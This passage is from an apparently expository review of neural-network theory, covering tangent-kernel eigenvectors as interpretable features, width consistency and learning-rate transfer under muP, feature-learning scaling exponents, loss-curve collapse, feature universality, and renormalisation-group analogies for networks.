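Lin used the number of frequencies in each network to decide how many eigenvectors to examine. A researcher who didn't know that number would need a visible gap in the eigenvalues to know where to stop. Greenspan and colleagues, who include Lin, treat such gaps as signs of a natural cutoff between learned features and irrelevant detail. Lin reported in an earlier version of the paper that the transformer's kernels did not show sharp gaps consistently across seeds.

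It is also unclear how much the tangent kernel adds to principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations. As Lin shows, every layerwise kernel in a transformer combines a similarity between gradients with a similarity between the activations that enter the layer. At the unembedding matrix the gradient part is constant, so the kernel only compares activations, and its eigenvectors are the ones PCA would give, except that PCA usually subtracts the mean. The same is true of the output weights of the hidden neurons and of the second layer in the first experiment, where squaring gives the waves in a + b and a − b twice the amplitude of the others. PCA on the hidden activations should therefore find the second block as well.

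### Grammar in a language model

The third experiment compares the two methods directly. Lin computed eigenvectors for Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model from Google, on passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The candidate features were grammatical categories of the next word, such as noun or past-tense verb. An automatic tagger supplied some of the labels, and Lin kept the labels that appeared in enough examples and with enough different words. An earlier version of the paper did not test a language model. Its first test used a toy network that stores more features than it has neurons, and individual eigenvectors matched individual features.

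The score for each category is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For both the eNTK and PCA, Lin reports the best candidate for each category, with the same number of candidates allowed. These are averages over three repeats with fresh samples of passages, for seven of the 14 categories:

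| Next word | Best eNTK eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verb | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Noun | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Any verb | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Pronoun | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Adverb | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Third-person word | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Across all categories and repeats, the eNTK outperformed PCA in 36 of 41 comparisons, by an average of about 0.03. Since PCA uses only the activations, this small but consistent advantage is a rough measure of what the gradients add.

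Picking the best of many candidates inflates both columns. For a category with only 30 examples, the score of a useless candidate varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 300 independent useless candidates would therefore score around 0.65. Scores of 0.95 and above are far above this, but scores near 0.8 are less impressive than they look.

Lin also lists the 20 passages that score highest on some eigenvectors. For one eigenvector in layer 16, the next word is always an infinitive. Fifteen of the passages end in "to", as in "Lily started to", so a detector for the word "to" would explain most of the list. The other five end in phrases such as "didn't" and "I can", which suggests that the eigenvector responds to something broader. For another eigenvector, in layer 15, the next word is a noun in 19 of the 20 passages, and the exception is "Girl" in the name "Little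 Girl".

Lists like these can help interpret an eigenvector without choosing the feature in advance. Most of Lin's evidence depends on features chosen in advance, either waves or grammatical categories. In the earlier version of the paper, Lin tried another approach on modular addition. Lin started with a random input and adjusted it to raise the score of an eigenvector that was known to match a wave. The input came to resemble a wave of the same frequency.

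### Causal tests and other kernels

All three experiments measure correlation, and an eigenvector can track infinitives even if the model never uses that information to choose the next word. A causal test would change the model along the eigenvector and check whether its grammar changes while other abilities stay intact. The direction Jᵀψ in weight space is a natural first choice because a small step along it shifts the outputs in the pattern ψ. This shift follows from the definition of the kernel, so only the effect on other behaviour would be informative.

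PCA is also a fairly weak baseline. SAEs were designed to find interpretable features, and comparing the same number of candidate features from each method would show whether the eNTK finds any that SAEs miss. It would also help to test larger models, since Gemma-3-270M is tiny by current standards. Lin names Loo and colleagues and Tsilivis and Kempe as the closest precedents, but both groups studied kernel eigenvectors in small image networks, as part of work on adversarial training.

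*The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines a kernel that doesn't require a choice between classes. The similarity of two inputs is the covariance of their losses when the network's weights vary randomly around their trained values. Two inputs are therefore similar if the same weight changes tend to raise the loss on both. The paper applies this kernel to a network trained on several modular-arithmetic tasks with p = 97.

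For small changes, this kernel is closely related to the eNTK. If every weight varies independently with variance s² and the network has one output, then to first order

Cov[ℓ(x), ℓ(x′)] ≈ s² ℓ′(x) ℓ′(x′) Θ(x, x′)

where ℓ is the loss and ℓ′ is its derivative with respect to the output. The loss kernel is then the eNTK weighted by the errors that remain. On examples that the network fits perfectly, ℓ′ is zero and this term vanishes, which leaves only the effects of curvature. The two kernels could therefore have quite different eigenvectors in a network that has finished grokking, even if both are useful for finding features.

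## Do networks of different widths and architectures behave alike?

Lin's transformers all learned modular addition, but they learned different frequencies when trained from different random seeds. Comparing only the trained networks' answers would not have revealed this difference, so predictions, scaling laws and features need separate tests.

### Agreement across widths

Under the maximal-update parametrisation (μP), training should change the features by the same amount at every large width. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained μP networks of many widths, mostly on data that never repeated. They looked for the width beyond which extra neurons changed almost nothing.

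| Network | Data | Training | Width needed for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-5M (5 million generated images) | One pass | About 128 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | Four passes | About 512 |
| Transformer | Wikitext-103 (text) | One pass | About 4,000 |

Engineers use networks this wide in practice. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

Very different networks can have the same average loss, so the other comparisons are more convincing. Vyas and colleagues found that wide networks gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test images and words. The networks' hidden-layer kernels also matched, as did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each word draws on the others. In the CIFAR-5M networks, training moved the distribution of preactivations well away from a Gaussian, and its new shape was the same across a large range of widths. These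 results favour the infinite-width limits with learned features. Networks with the lazy scaling were not as consistent.

The agreement weakens during training. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks follow the wide ones at first but then fall behind, and wider networks stay on the common curve for longer. Theories that send the number of examples P and the width N to infinity together suggest something similar, because P keeps rising while N stays fixed. But these theories describe noisy training at equilibrium and can't predict when a particular network will leave the curve.

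Random initial weights explain only part of the gap, because even the averaged output of several narrow networks performed worse than one wide network. Late in training, the loss approached its wide-network value as a power of the width N. The exponent depended on the task and was clearly different from 1, whereas an expansion in 1/N around the μP limit predicts an exponent of 1 for every task. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, doubling the width would close 29% of the remaining gap, compared with half for an exponent of 1.

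Vyas and colleagues traced much of this gap to the kernel. After training on CIFAR-5M, the kernels had nearly the same eigenvalues at every width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay in modes that the kernel learns slowly. Pacelli and colleagues derived the reverse for simple networks at equilibrium: the eigenvalues change by a common factor and the eigenvectors stay the same.

Training on repeated data weakened the agreement further. On 50,000 images, half with noisy labels, some averages of narrow networks even outperformed averages of wide ones.

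### Learning rates that carry over

If the final loss at each learning rate approaches a limit as N grows, the best learning rate should approach a limit too. An engineer could then save a great deal of computation by tuning the learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one, a method called hyperparameter transfer. In the lecture slides *Scaling neural networks*, Pehlevan attributes the method's success to the consistent behaviour that Vyas and colleagues measured.

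Recent tests on mixture-of-experts models support this. These models send each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of their many alternative blocks, called experts. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) started with a model of width 256 with 16 experts, then made it two, four and eight times wider, with proportionally more experts. After 1.3 billion training tokens, the same learning rate worked best for all the models under μP, but not under the standard parametrisation.

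Transfer across depth needs a further rule. Suppose that each block of a residual network has two weight matrices and that the network multiplies the block's output by L^(−c):

h_new = h + L^(−c) W₂W₁h

If training changes each matrix by an amount Δ in a helpful direction, the L blocks together change the output by L × L^(−c) × Δ. For this to be of order 1, Δ must be of order L^(c−1). The part of the change that involves both matrices at once is then of order

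L × L^(−c) × Δ² = L^(c−1)

With c = ½, the value that keeps random contributions at order 1, the nonlinear part is about 0.1 for 100 blocks and vanishes as the depth grows. Each block then responds almost linearly to changes in its own weights, so the blocks are lazy even though the network as a whole learns features. With c = 1, the nonlinear part remains at any depth.

*Don't be lazy* (2025) introduces CompleteP, a version of the c = 1 rule that let hyperparameters transfer across depth and used 12–34% less computation than the previous best method. The paper also shows that hyperparameters can transfer between networks whose layers are lazy, so transfer does not prove that every layer is learning features.

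Transfer is not unique to μP either. *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, by Li, lets depth L and width N grow together with L/N fixed, the setting where Hanin and Nica found a random kernel. The activation function has to become more nearly linear as the network grows, and the learning rate has to fall as 1/L. The features still move, although the hidden weights change by less than μP's definition of a maximal update requires. Li also reports transfer in this limit, which shows that a theory built on the ratio L/N can accommodate it too, but those results are preliminary and the calculation covers a single step of training.

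Differences in training time are harder to handle than differences in width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirms that μP transfers the peak learning rate across widths in mixture-of-experts models, but finds that longer runs need a smaller one. The paper corrects for this with a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long uses half the learning rate. The infinite-width limit provides no such rule because it holds the number of training steps fixed.

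Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) criticize μP more strongly in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They find that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay keeps changes in the internal representations similar across widths, and μP mostly acts like a warm-up period with a low learning rate.

A short calculation shows how weight decay could do this. Many layers normalise their output, so only the direction of their weights matters. Let R be the length of the weight vector. Each step shrinks it by a fraction δ and adds an update of length u, roughly at right angles to it. The length settles when the shrinkage cancels the growth:

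2δR² = u²

Each step then turns the weights by an angle of about u/R = √(2δ). For δ = 0.0001 this is 0.014 radians, or about 0.8 degrees. For a given δ, the angle doesn't depend on the width or the initial size of the weights. In the standard version of the AdamW optimiser, δ is the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient, so lowering the learning rate in a wider network also lowers δ. A variant called independent weight decay keeps δ fixed, and Kosson and colleagues say their account explains why μP needs this variant for good transfer.

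Other measurements support part of this account. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites work in which μP transfer worked mainly early in training and needed adjusted weight decay later. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues that engineers should transfer an effective learning rate, which depends on both the learning rate and weight decay. However, *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that very stable parametrisations transfer reliably without weight decay, and that weight decay alone cannot make unstable ones transfer reliably. Transfer also becomes less robust when training length grows with model size, as it usually does when developers train large models.

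*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that even if the best learning rate converges as width grows, it may do so too slowly to be useful. Near the optimum, the extra loss grows as the square of the tuning error. Suppose that tuning at width N leaves an error of N^(−1/4), while the loss is only 1/N above its infinite-width value. At N = 10,000, the tuning error adds about 0.01 to the loss, while infinite width would reduce the loss by only 0.0001. The same paper cites a proof by Hayou that the best learning rate converges for deep linear networks under μP, but the proof covers only full-batch gradient descent.

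I take transfer as moderate evidence for a common limit across widths. It works too often to be a coincidence, but weight decay can produce much of it without the mechanism μP's designers intended.

### Do the data set the exponent?

Early measurements suggested that scaling exponents depend more on the task than on the network. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better models reduced the error but did not appear to change the exponent.

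Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran measured learning curves and found that widening their network barely changed its exponent. But the network's exponent was clearly higher than that of its infinite-width kernel on the same images, so the data alone do not determine the exponent.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated when feature learning should make a difference. As before, let the eigenvalues of the initial kernel fall as k⁻ᵃ and the squared target coefficients as k⁻ᵇ. A lazy network trained on fresh data learns mode k once λ_k t is about 1, where t is the training time. Time plays the part that P/κ played in the earlier formula, so the loss falls as

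t^(−s), with s = (b − 1)/a

A target is hard if s is below 1 and easy if s is above 1. With feature learning, the loss falls as t^(−χ), where

χ = s × max{1, 2/(1 + s)}

The exponent rises for hard targets and stays the same for easy ones. To fit more and more of a hard target, the weights must keep growing, and they enlarge the kernel as they grow. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues the kernel grows as t^(1−χ). The network then learns as much in time t as a lazy network would in time t^(2−χ), so its loss is t^(−s(2−χ)). This must equal t^(−χ), which gives

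χ = s(2 − χ), or χ = 2s/(1 + s)

For an easy target, the weights and the kernel both approach a finite size. Feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor.

| Target | Lazy exponent | Exponent with feature learning | Extra training to halve the loss, lazy | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, s = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 32 times | 8 times |
| Hard, s = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
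| Easy, s = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

The middle row is the earlier example with a = b = 2. In this case, training for 100 times as long reduces the lazy network's loss tenfold and the feature-learning network's loss about 22-fold.

Feature learning also changes the best way to divide compute, measured as the number of parameters M times the training time, between model size and training time. For a = b = 2, limited model size leaves a loss of order 1/M, and the best split balances this against the loss from limited training time. With 1,000 times the compute, a lazy model should be 10 times larger and train for 100 times as long, while a feature-learning model should be about 16 times larger and train for 63 times as long.

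The theory describes a simple model that can recombine the features of the initial kernel but cannot create new ones. Bordelon and colleagues nevertheless found that it predicted the exponents of nonlinear networks quite well. They trained fully connected networks under μP to fit functions on a circle. The target's waves had amplitudes falling as k^(−q), and the activation function was ReLU raised to a power m, which gives

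s = (2q − 1)/(2m)

For q = 1, this gives s = 0.5 for ordinary ReLU and 0.25 for squared ReLU, so feature-learning networks should have exponents of 0.67 and 0.4. With the same data, changing only the activation function would change the scaling law. In their experiments, changing the activation function for a fixed target changed the exponent as predicted.

The theory also matched the measured curves on a million generated images of digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss of convolutional networks with strong feature learning first followed the prediction, then fell faster than predicted. The networks may have learned features that the initial kernel lacked.

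These results favour theories in which the kernel changes shape at infinite width. Theories that keep the kernel fixed can predict the exponent for easy targets, but measurements on real datasets usually give s below 1. The data still determine b and help determine a.

Because χ rises with s in the formula, an architecture that learns a hard target faster in the lazy limit should also learn it faster with feature learning. If further tests confirm this, researchers could rank architectures by their kernels, even though the kernels predict the wrong exponents.

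### Loss curves that collapse

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared whole loss curves, not just the exponents that describe their slopes. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess games, and seven-layer fully connected networks on an artificial regression task. They trained each model for roughly the time that minimizes loss for the compute used.

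For each model, Qiu and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the irreducible loss, which even an unlimited model could not remove. They divided the remainder by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Within each family of models, the curves for different sizes fell on top of one another. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes were smaller than the usual variation between random seeds for up to half of training. They call this supercollapse. It occurs because a run whose loss is high by chance near the end also has a high final loss, so dividing by the final loss cancels much of the random variation.

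Part of the explanation is ordinary algebra. Suppose that the loss of a model with M parameters after t tokens is

loss = c + t^(−μ) + M^(−ν)

where c is the irreducible loss. With compute proportional to tM, the best training length satisfies μt^(−μ) = νM^(−ν). After a fraction x of this training, the rescaled loss is

(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1), with r = ν/μ

The model size cancels out, so when μ = ν = ½, every model's remaining loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

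If the training length grows too quickly with model size, the cancellation fails. In the same example, the best length is proportional to M. If the length is instead proportional to M^1.2, the value 1.5 falls to about 1.45 for a model eight times larger. This 3% difference would be hard to see in raw loss curves, but it is visible when the collapse is this tight.

The collapse failed when Qiu and colleagues raised the exponent for the chess transformers from 1.02 to 1.2. It also failed when they subtracted the wrong irreducible loss, and when they used one learning rate for all widths instead of μP, even among small models with almost identical final losses. Each learning-rate schedule has its own curve, so the shape is shared across model sizes but not across training methods.

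Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the test to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, changing width, depth, batch size and weight decay together. The curves collapsed when the models shared a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of training tokens to parameters, and a normalised optimiser timescale

τ = 1/(δT)

where δ is again the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step and T is the number of steps. This timescale is the share of training over which the optimiser averages its updates. For δ = 0.0001 and T = 100,000, τ is 0.1, so the final weights mostly reflect the last tenth of training. Meta's Llama-2 models differ in τ and in tokens per parameter, and their curves do not collapse.

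The collapse was tight at 80 tokens per parameter. At 20, the curves differed slightly early in training, which Bergsma and colleagues attribute to different warm-up periods. At 234, the larger models improved faster than expected on the training data late in the run, but their loss on held-out data stayed on the projected curve.

They also used the collapse to find a bug in the training of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but comparison with a smaller model showed that the larger model had left the common curve at about 60%, when the job restarted on different computing resources. The cause was a numerical error that appeared only at certain batch sizes.

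### Why a common curve need not mean a common fixed point

Different magnetic materials share critical exponents because renormalisation takes them to the same fixed point. The collapse of loss curves does not by itself imply a similar mechanism, because the algebra above assumes only two power laws and a well-chosen training length, and does not explain where the power laws come from.

The optimiser can also produce a collapse. Bergsma and colleagues reproduce the effect of τ with a single weight trained on a quadratic loss with noisy gradients. Once the weight's starting value no longer matters, its rescaled loss depends only on τ and the fraction of training completed. This model has no layers or features, so two networks' curves could match simply because the networks share an optimiser. Sweeps of real networks support this reading. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size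 altered the curve in the same way whenever it changed τ by the same amount.

A common dataset can likewise lead different kernels to the same exponent, if it gives them the same decay rates a and b.

Measuring how quickly differences disappear would give better evidence. In the hot magnet, the excess kurtosis halves at every round regardless of the initial spins, so the fixed point predicts both the limit and the rate of approach to it. Vyas and colleagues found that the rate at which differences between widths disappear depends on the task. This supports a limit for each task, but not a single fixed point with the same rates for all tasks. Researchers could go further by changing the architecture, data and optimiser one at a time.

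### The same features, or the same family?

Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out part of a computation. For example, they found curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, in several well-known image networks. They acknowledged that their evidence was largely anecdotal.

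Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested the idea on a task with a known mathematical structure in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained small networks to combine two elements of a group, such as two ways of shuffling a set of objects. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. They found that the networks score each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

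trace[ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹]

When c is the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix, which gives the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which contains the waves that Lin found in kernel eigenvectors.

Networks with different architectures used this method, but they differed in which representations they learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore describe the evidence for universality as mixed. They could predict the family of solutions but not which members of it a particular network would learn. For addition modulo 29, a network that uses two of the 14 frequencies could use any of 91 pairs, and one that uses four could use any of 1,001 sets.

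The task's symmetry helps explain this freedom. Multiplying every number by 12, modulo 29, reorders the numbers and preserves addition, but it turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 12. The full addition table therefore favors neither frequency, and small chance differences in the initial weights or the choice of training examples can determine which one a network learns. Photographs and text lack this exact symmetry, so features learned from them may be more reproducible.

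These differences in frequency are hard to reconcile with the infinite-width theory. When the μP limit is unique, its kernels don't depend on the random initial weights, so networks that learn different frequencies because of their seeds cannot all be close to that limit, even if their final losses are similar. The Bayesian version of the theory can account for them more easily, because it allows a mixture of several solutions with different kernels.

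*Towards Universality* (2024) compares a transformer language model with Mamba, which passes information along the text in a running summary instead of using attention. Most of the features extracted with sparse autoencoders were similar in the two models. Both also had induction circuits, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The circuits had similar structures, but Mamba stored information about each token one position after the token.

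This is some of the best evidence for shared features, because the architectures differ so much. But language models learn from broadly similar text, so grammar and common phrases could lead both architectures to the same features without any deeper similarity in how they learn.

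## Is renormalisation of neural networks more than an analogy?

Different networks can follow the same curve because they share an optimiser or dataset, even without the common fixed point that explains such agreement in magnets. To show that networks also have a fixed point, a theorist must first define a renormalisation step for them, and published definitions use "scale" to mean different things.

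Three questions help to compare the schemes. The first is whether each step rescales as well as discards. In the hot magnet, summing spins in pairs without dividing by √2 would double the variance every round. The procedure would still compress the system, but it would have no fixed point and so no relevant or irrelevant disturbances. The second question is whether the scheme describes trained networks or just random ones, and the third is whether it has predicted a number that someone later measured.

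### The Boltzmann machine dispute

Mehta and Schwab made the strongest early claim in *An exact mapping between the variational renormalization group and deep learning* (2014). They studied restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn a probability distribution instead of a function. Each machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. It assigns an energy E(v, h) to each combination of their values, with probability proportional to e^(−E).

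On the physics side they used a method of Leo Kadanoff's. Let v be the spins of a magnet with energy H(v), and let h be a smaller set of coarse spins. A function T(v, h) determines how the coarse spins depend on the fine ones, and the coarse energy H′ follows from

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v, h) − H(v))

The step is exact if Σ_h e^(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v. The mapping sets T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h), which turns this condition into

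Σ_h e^(−E(v, h)) = e^(−H(v))

The left-hand side is the machine's distribution over visible units and the right-hand side is the magnet's, so training is perfect if and only if the coarse-graining is exact.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick disputed the mapping in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017). Schwab and Mehta had already answered its preprint in a 2016 comment, arguing that the critics misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure.

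The algebra is easy to check, but it guarantees less than the word "renormalisation" suggests. The exactness condition also holds if the coarse spins are coin flips independent of v, a rule that discards all information about v. A restricted Boltzmann machine cannot use such a rule for an interacting magnet, because its visible units have no direct connections and the hidden units must account for every correlation between them. But those correlations include the short-range ones that renormalisation aims to remove. According to Greenspan and colleagues, later work suggests that without further assumptions these machines do not always find the large-scale features physicists look for.

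Koch-Janusz and Ringel added such an assumption in *Mutual information, neural networks and the renormalization group* (2018). Their method takes a small region of a system, ignores a buffer zone around it, and searches for the short summary of the region that gives the most information about the system beyond the buffer. In a magnet, the region's total spin is a good summary, while the difference between two neighbouring spins gives almost no information about distant ones. This is real coarse-graining, but it uses machine learning to renormalise physical systems, not neural networks.

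### Network outputs as a field

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner moved the discussion from hidden units to outputs in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2021). A field is a quantity with a value at every point, such as the temperature in a room, and a network's output has a value at every input. Random weights therefore produce a random field. Physicists describe random fields with an action S, a number for each function f that makes f rarer the larger it is:

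p(f) ∝ e^(−S[f])

At infinite width the action contains only products of two outputs,

S[f] = ½ ∫∫ f(x) K⁻¹(x, x′) f(x′) dx dx′

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the NNGP kernel. Physicists call this a free theory. At finite width the action also has interaction terms that multiply four, six or more outputs. With independent weights, an r-th order term is proportional to N^(1−r/2), because N neurons each contribute r factors of 1/√N. At N = 100, the fourth-order term has a factor of 1/100 and the sixth-order term a factor of 1/10,000.

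The renormalisation step changes the range of allowed inputs. Suppose there is a single input coordinate between −Λ and Λ, and the fourth-order term is g ∫ f(x)⁴ dx. To first order, the non-Gaussian part of the correlation between four outputs is then proportional to

g ∫ K(x₁, y) K(x₂, y) K(x₃, y) K(x₄, y) dy

with y running from −Λ to Λ. The network's correlations at four given inputs cannot depend on where a theorist draws the boundary, so g has to compensate for any change in Λ. For linear and ReLU networks without biases, K grows in proportion to |y|, and the integral grows as Λ⁵. Doubling the range therefore reduces g by a factor of 32.

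This is a flow with a calculable exponent, but it follows from requiring the outputs to stay the same. Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, replace that requirement with an explicit average over fine detail. They report that Halverson and colleagues checked the field description against finite networks, but those networks were untrained. The ordering of terms by powers of N relies on independent weights. Training correlates the weights, and Greenspan and colleagues note that the terms then no longer scale with N alone.

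### Changing the spread of the weights

Erbin and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer and an exponential activation function, normalised so that the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. Leaving out the output bias, it is

K(x, x′) = σ_W² exp(−σ_W² |x − x′|² / 2d)

where d is the number of input coordinates and σ_W sets the spread of the weights in both layers. Outputs at two inputs are strongly correlated if the inputs are closer than about √d/σ_W.

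They define two kinds of flow. The passive flow coarsens the resolution of the data while the network stays fixed, and the active flow changes σ_W while the resolution stays fixed. The two are closely related because only the ratio of the correlation distance to the resolution matters. If the outputs are correlated over a distance of 10 and the data have a resolution of 1, the ratio falls from 10 to 5 either when the resolution is coarsened to 2 or when σ_W is doubled, which halves the correlation distance.

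For a random network, the full correlation between two outputs is known exactly, including finite-width effects, but the microscopic theory is unknown. This reverses the usual situation in physics, where physicists know the microscopic theory and work out the large-scale behaviour from it. Erbin and colleagues use the exact correlation to solve flow equations that normally need cruder approximations, and their method does not require weak interactions.

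This scheme both averages and rescales, so it comes closer to textbook renormalisation. Its main prediction is that results at one σ_W determine the results at any other. For this network, however, a simple change of units gives the same prediction, because doubling σ_W has exactly the same effect, at any width, as doubling the input and then doubling the output. Erbin and colleagues describe their numerical results as preliminary, and they leave out training.

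### Discarding what the data cannot fix

In *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024) define scale by how well the data determine each weight. They measure this with Fisher information, which is large when a small change in a weight noticeably changes the probabilities the model assigns to the data. Weights with little Fisher information are called "sloppy", and weights with a lot are called "stiff".

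Take the model

f(x) = w₁x₁ + 0.01 w₂x₂

with independent inputs of variance 1, output noise of variance 1, and standard normal starting distributions for both weights. The Fisher information per example is 1 for w₁ and 0.0001 for w₂. After 100 examples, Bayes's theorem gives w₁ a standard deviation of about 0.10, but w₂ still has one of 0.995, barely less than the 1 it started with. Replacing w₂ with a fresh random draw would do almost no harm. After a million examples, w₂ has a standard deviation of 0.10 as well, and replacing it would throw away something the model has learned.

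The amount of data thus sets the cutoff. In this linear example the kernel eigenvalues are also 1 and 0.0001, so Bayesian renormalisation discards the same things as an RG that removes unlearnable kernel modes. The two definitions of scale agree here, but they may not in a network that learns features.

Jessica Howard and colleagues tested the procedure on an ensemble of ReLU networks, with hidden layers of 10, 10 and about 2,000 neurons, trained on 200 examples of a simple polynomial in two inputs. They computed the Fisher information of every weight, replaced all weights whose Fisher information was below a cutoff with fresh draws from the initial distribution, and repeated this with higher cutoffs. The average loss hardly changed up to a critical cutoff, then rose steeply. The spread of outputs across the ensemble also increased sharply at that cutoff.

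This is the only field-theory scheme here that its authors applied to networks they had trained. But they read the critical cutoff off the plot rather than predicting it. A flat stretch is also unsurprising, because 200 examples can fix at most 200 independent directions in a space of more than 20,000 weights. Another problem is that the test ranks individual weights rather than directions. If the output depends only on u + v, both weights have plenty of Fisher information even though the data don't constrain u − v. The paper acknowledges that ranking directions would be more meaningful, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

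Their link to conventional renormalisation is an infinitely wide network with a cosine-based activation function. In terms of the frequency p of a wave over the inputs, its kernel is

A / (p² + m²)

In physics, m is the mass of a particle, and 1/m is the distance over which the field is correlated. Jessica Howard and colleagues interpret Bayesian renormalisation of this network as a change in the mass. But only A changes with the cutoff in their formula, so the outputs get larger or smaller while staying correlated over the same distance. The calculation also treats the trained output weights as independent of the random hidden weights, so the average prediction is zero at every input, whatever the target. The example connects two formalisms, but it does not describe what a network has learned.

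### The Gaussian limit as a fixed point

A more recent proposal treats the infinite-width limit itself as the fixed point and finite-width corrections as disturbances to it. Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, classify these corrections as relevant, irrelevant or marginal. (The first author is Eric Howard, not Jessica Howard.) They illustrate the idea with an equation for the strength g of an interaction,

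dg/dℓ = yg − ag²

where ℓ is the logarithm of the scale. It has one fixed point at g = 0, the Gaussian limit, and another at g = y/a. They suggest that architectures which flow to the same fixed point, with the same disturbances around it, belong to one universality class.

Eric Howard and colleagues get their numerical results from random networks with one hidden layer. The error in the kernel falls as 1/√N and the excess kurtosis as 1/N, as the central limit theorem requires for any sum of independent terms. If ℓ is the logarithm of the width, a strength that falls as 1/N gives y = −1. The Gaussian fixed point then attracts everything near it, and for positive a the second fixed point sits at a negative g that none of their measurements reach. They call the framework "purely conceptual" and the equation schematic, and they leave open how to define scale and locality and how training changes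 the action.

| Scheme | What "scale" means | Rescales as well as discards? | Trained networks? | Predicted a number later measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Schwab | Layer of hidden units | No | Boltzmann machines only | No |
| Halverson and colleagues | Range of inputs | Adjusts couplings without averaging | Possible in principle | Correlations in random networks |
| Erbin and colleagues | Data resolution or spread of weights | Yes | No | Preliminary checks |
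| Jessica Howard and colleagues | Fisher information | Mostly discards | Yes | No |
| Eric Howard and colleagues | Left open | Only schematically | No | Only central-limit scaling |

An RG over the modes of a kernel has a better quantitative record. It removes the modes that there are too few data to learn and represents their effect as a larger ridge. Greenspan and colleagues say it predicts how the squared error falls on many real datasets. But it uses a fixed kernel, so the best numerical support for renormalisation comes from networks that do not learn features.

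### Locality, gaps and the choice of scale

Renormalisation works well in physics partly because interactions are mostly local. An atom affects its neighbours strongly and distant atoms weakly, so the effect of a small disturbance fades with distance. Images and text have a similar kind of locality among neighbouring pixels and words, but the columns of a spreadsheet have no natural order. Even in a magnet, a careless renormalisation step can destroy locality. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of removing a regular subset of the spins from a two-dimensional magnet. The exact description of the remaining spins has long-range couplings, and deleting these couplings makes the description inexact.

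There are several replies. Fisher information does not require a distance between inputs. Erbin and colleagues point to research on quantum gravity in which locality emerges from how interactions scale, without an assumed background space. Grosvenor and Jefferson, in *The edge of chaos: quantum field theory and deep neural networks* (2022), treat depth as continuous, which provides a real distance between layers, though so far only for untrained networks. Greenspan and colleagues point out that a renormalisation step for a critical magnet can be local in one set of variables and non-local in an equivalent set. A network that looks non-local might therefore look simpler in other variables.

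Discrete spectra cause a different problem. The smooth flows of field theory remove an infinitesimally thin layer of modes at each step, but many kernel eigenvalues can be equal. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, and the linear and quadratic modes each contribute half of a total eigenvalue sum of 1, then the 1,000 linear modes have eigenvalues of 0.0005 and the roughly 500,000 quadratic modes have eigenvalues of 0.000001. As the cutoff rises past 0.000001, all the quadratic modes vanish at once, and no more modes vanish until it reaches 0.0005. No smooth flow equation describes this. But physicists also use methods that proceed in finite steps, such as grouping spins in pairs, so a flow with jumps is inconvenient but still legitimate.

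The lack of a canonical scale is harder to answer. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect a single correct scheme, and observe that in physics many different flows lead to the same renormalised theory. This defence works for magnets because different schemes agree on the exponents, but for networks even the sign of an exponent can depend on the choice of scale. By Yaida's formula, the non-Gaussian part of a random deep network's output is an irrelevant correction if width is the scale, since it halves when the width doubles, but it grows if depth is the scale, roughly doubling when the depth doubles.

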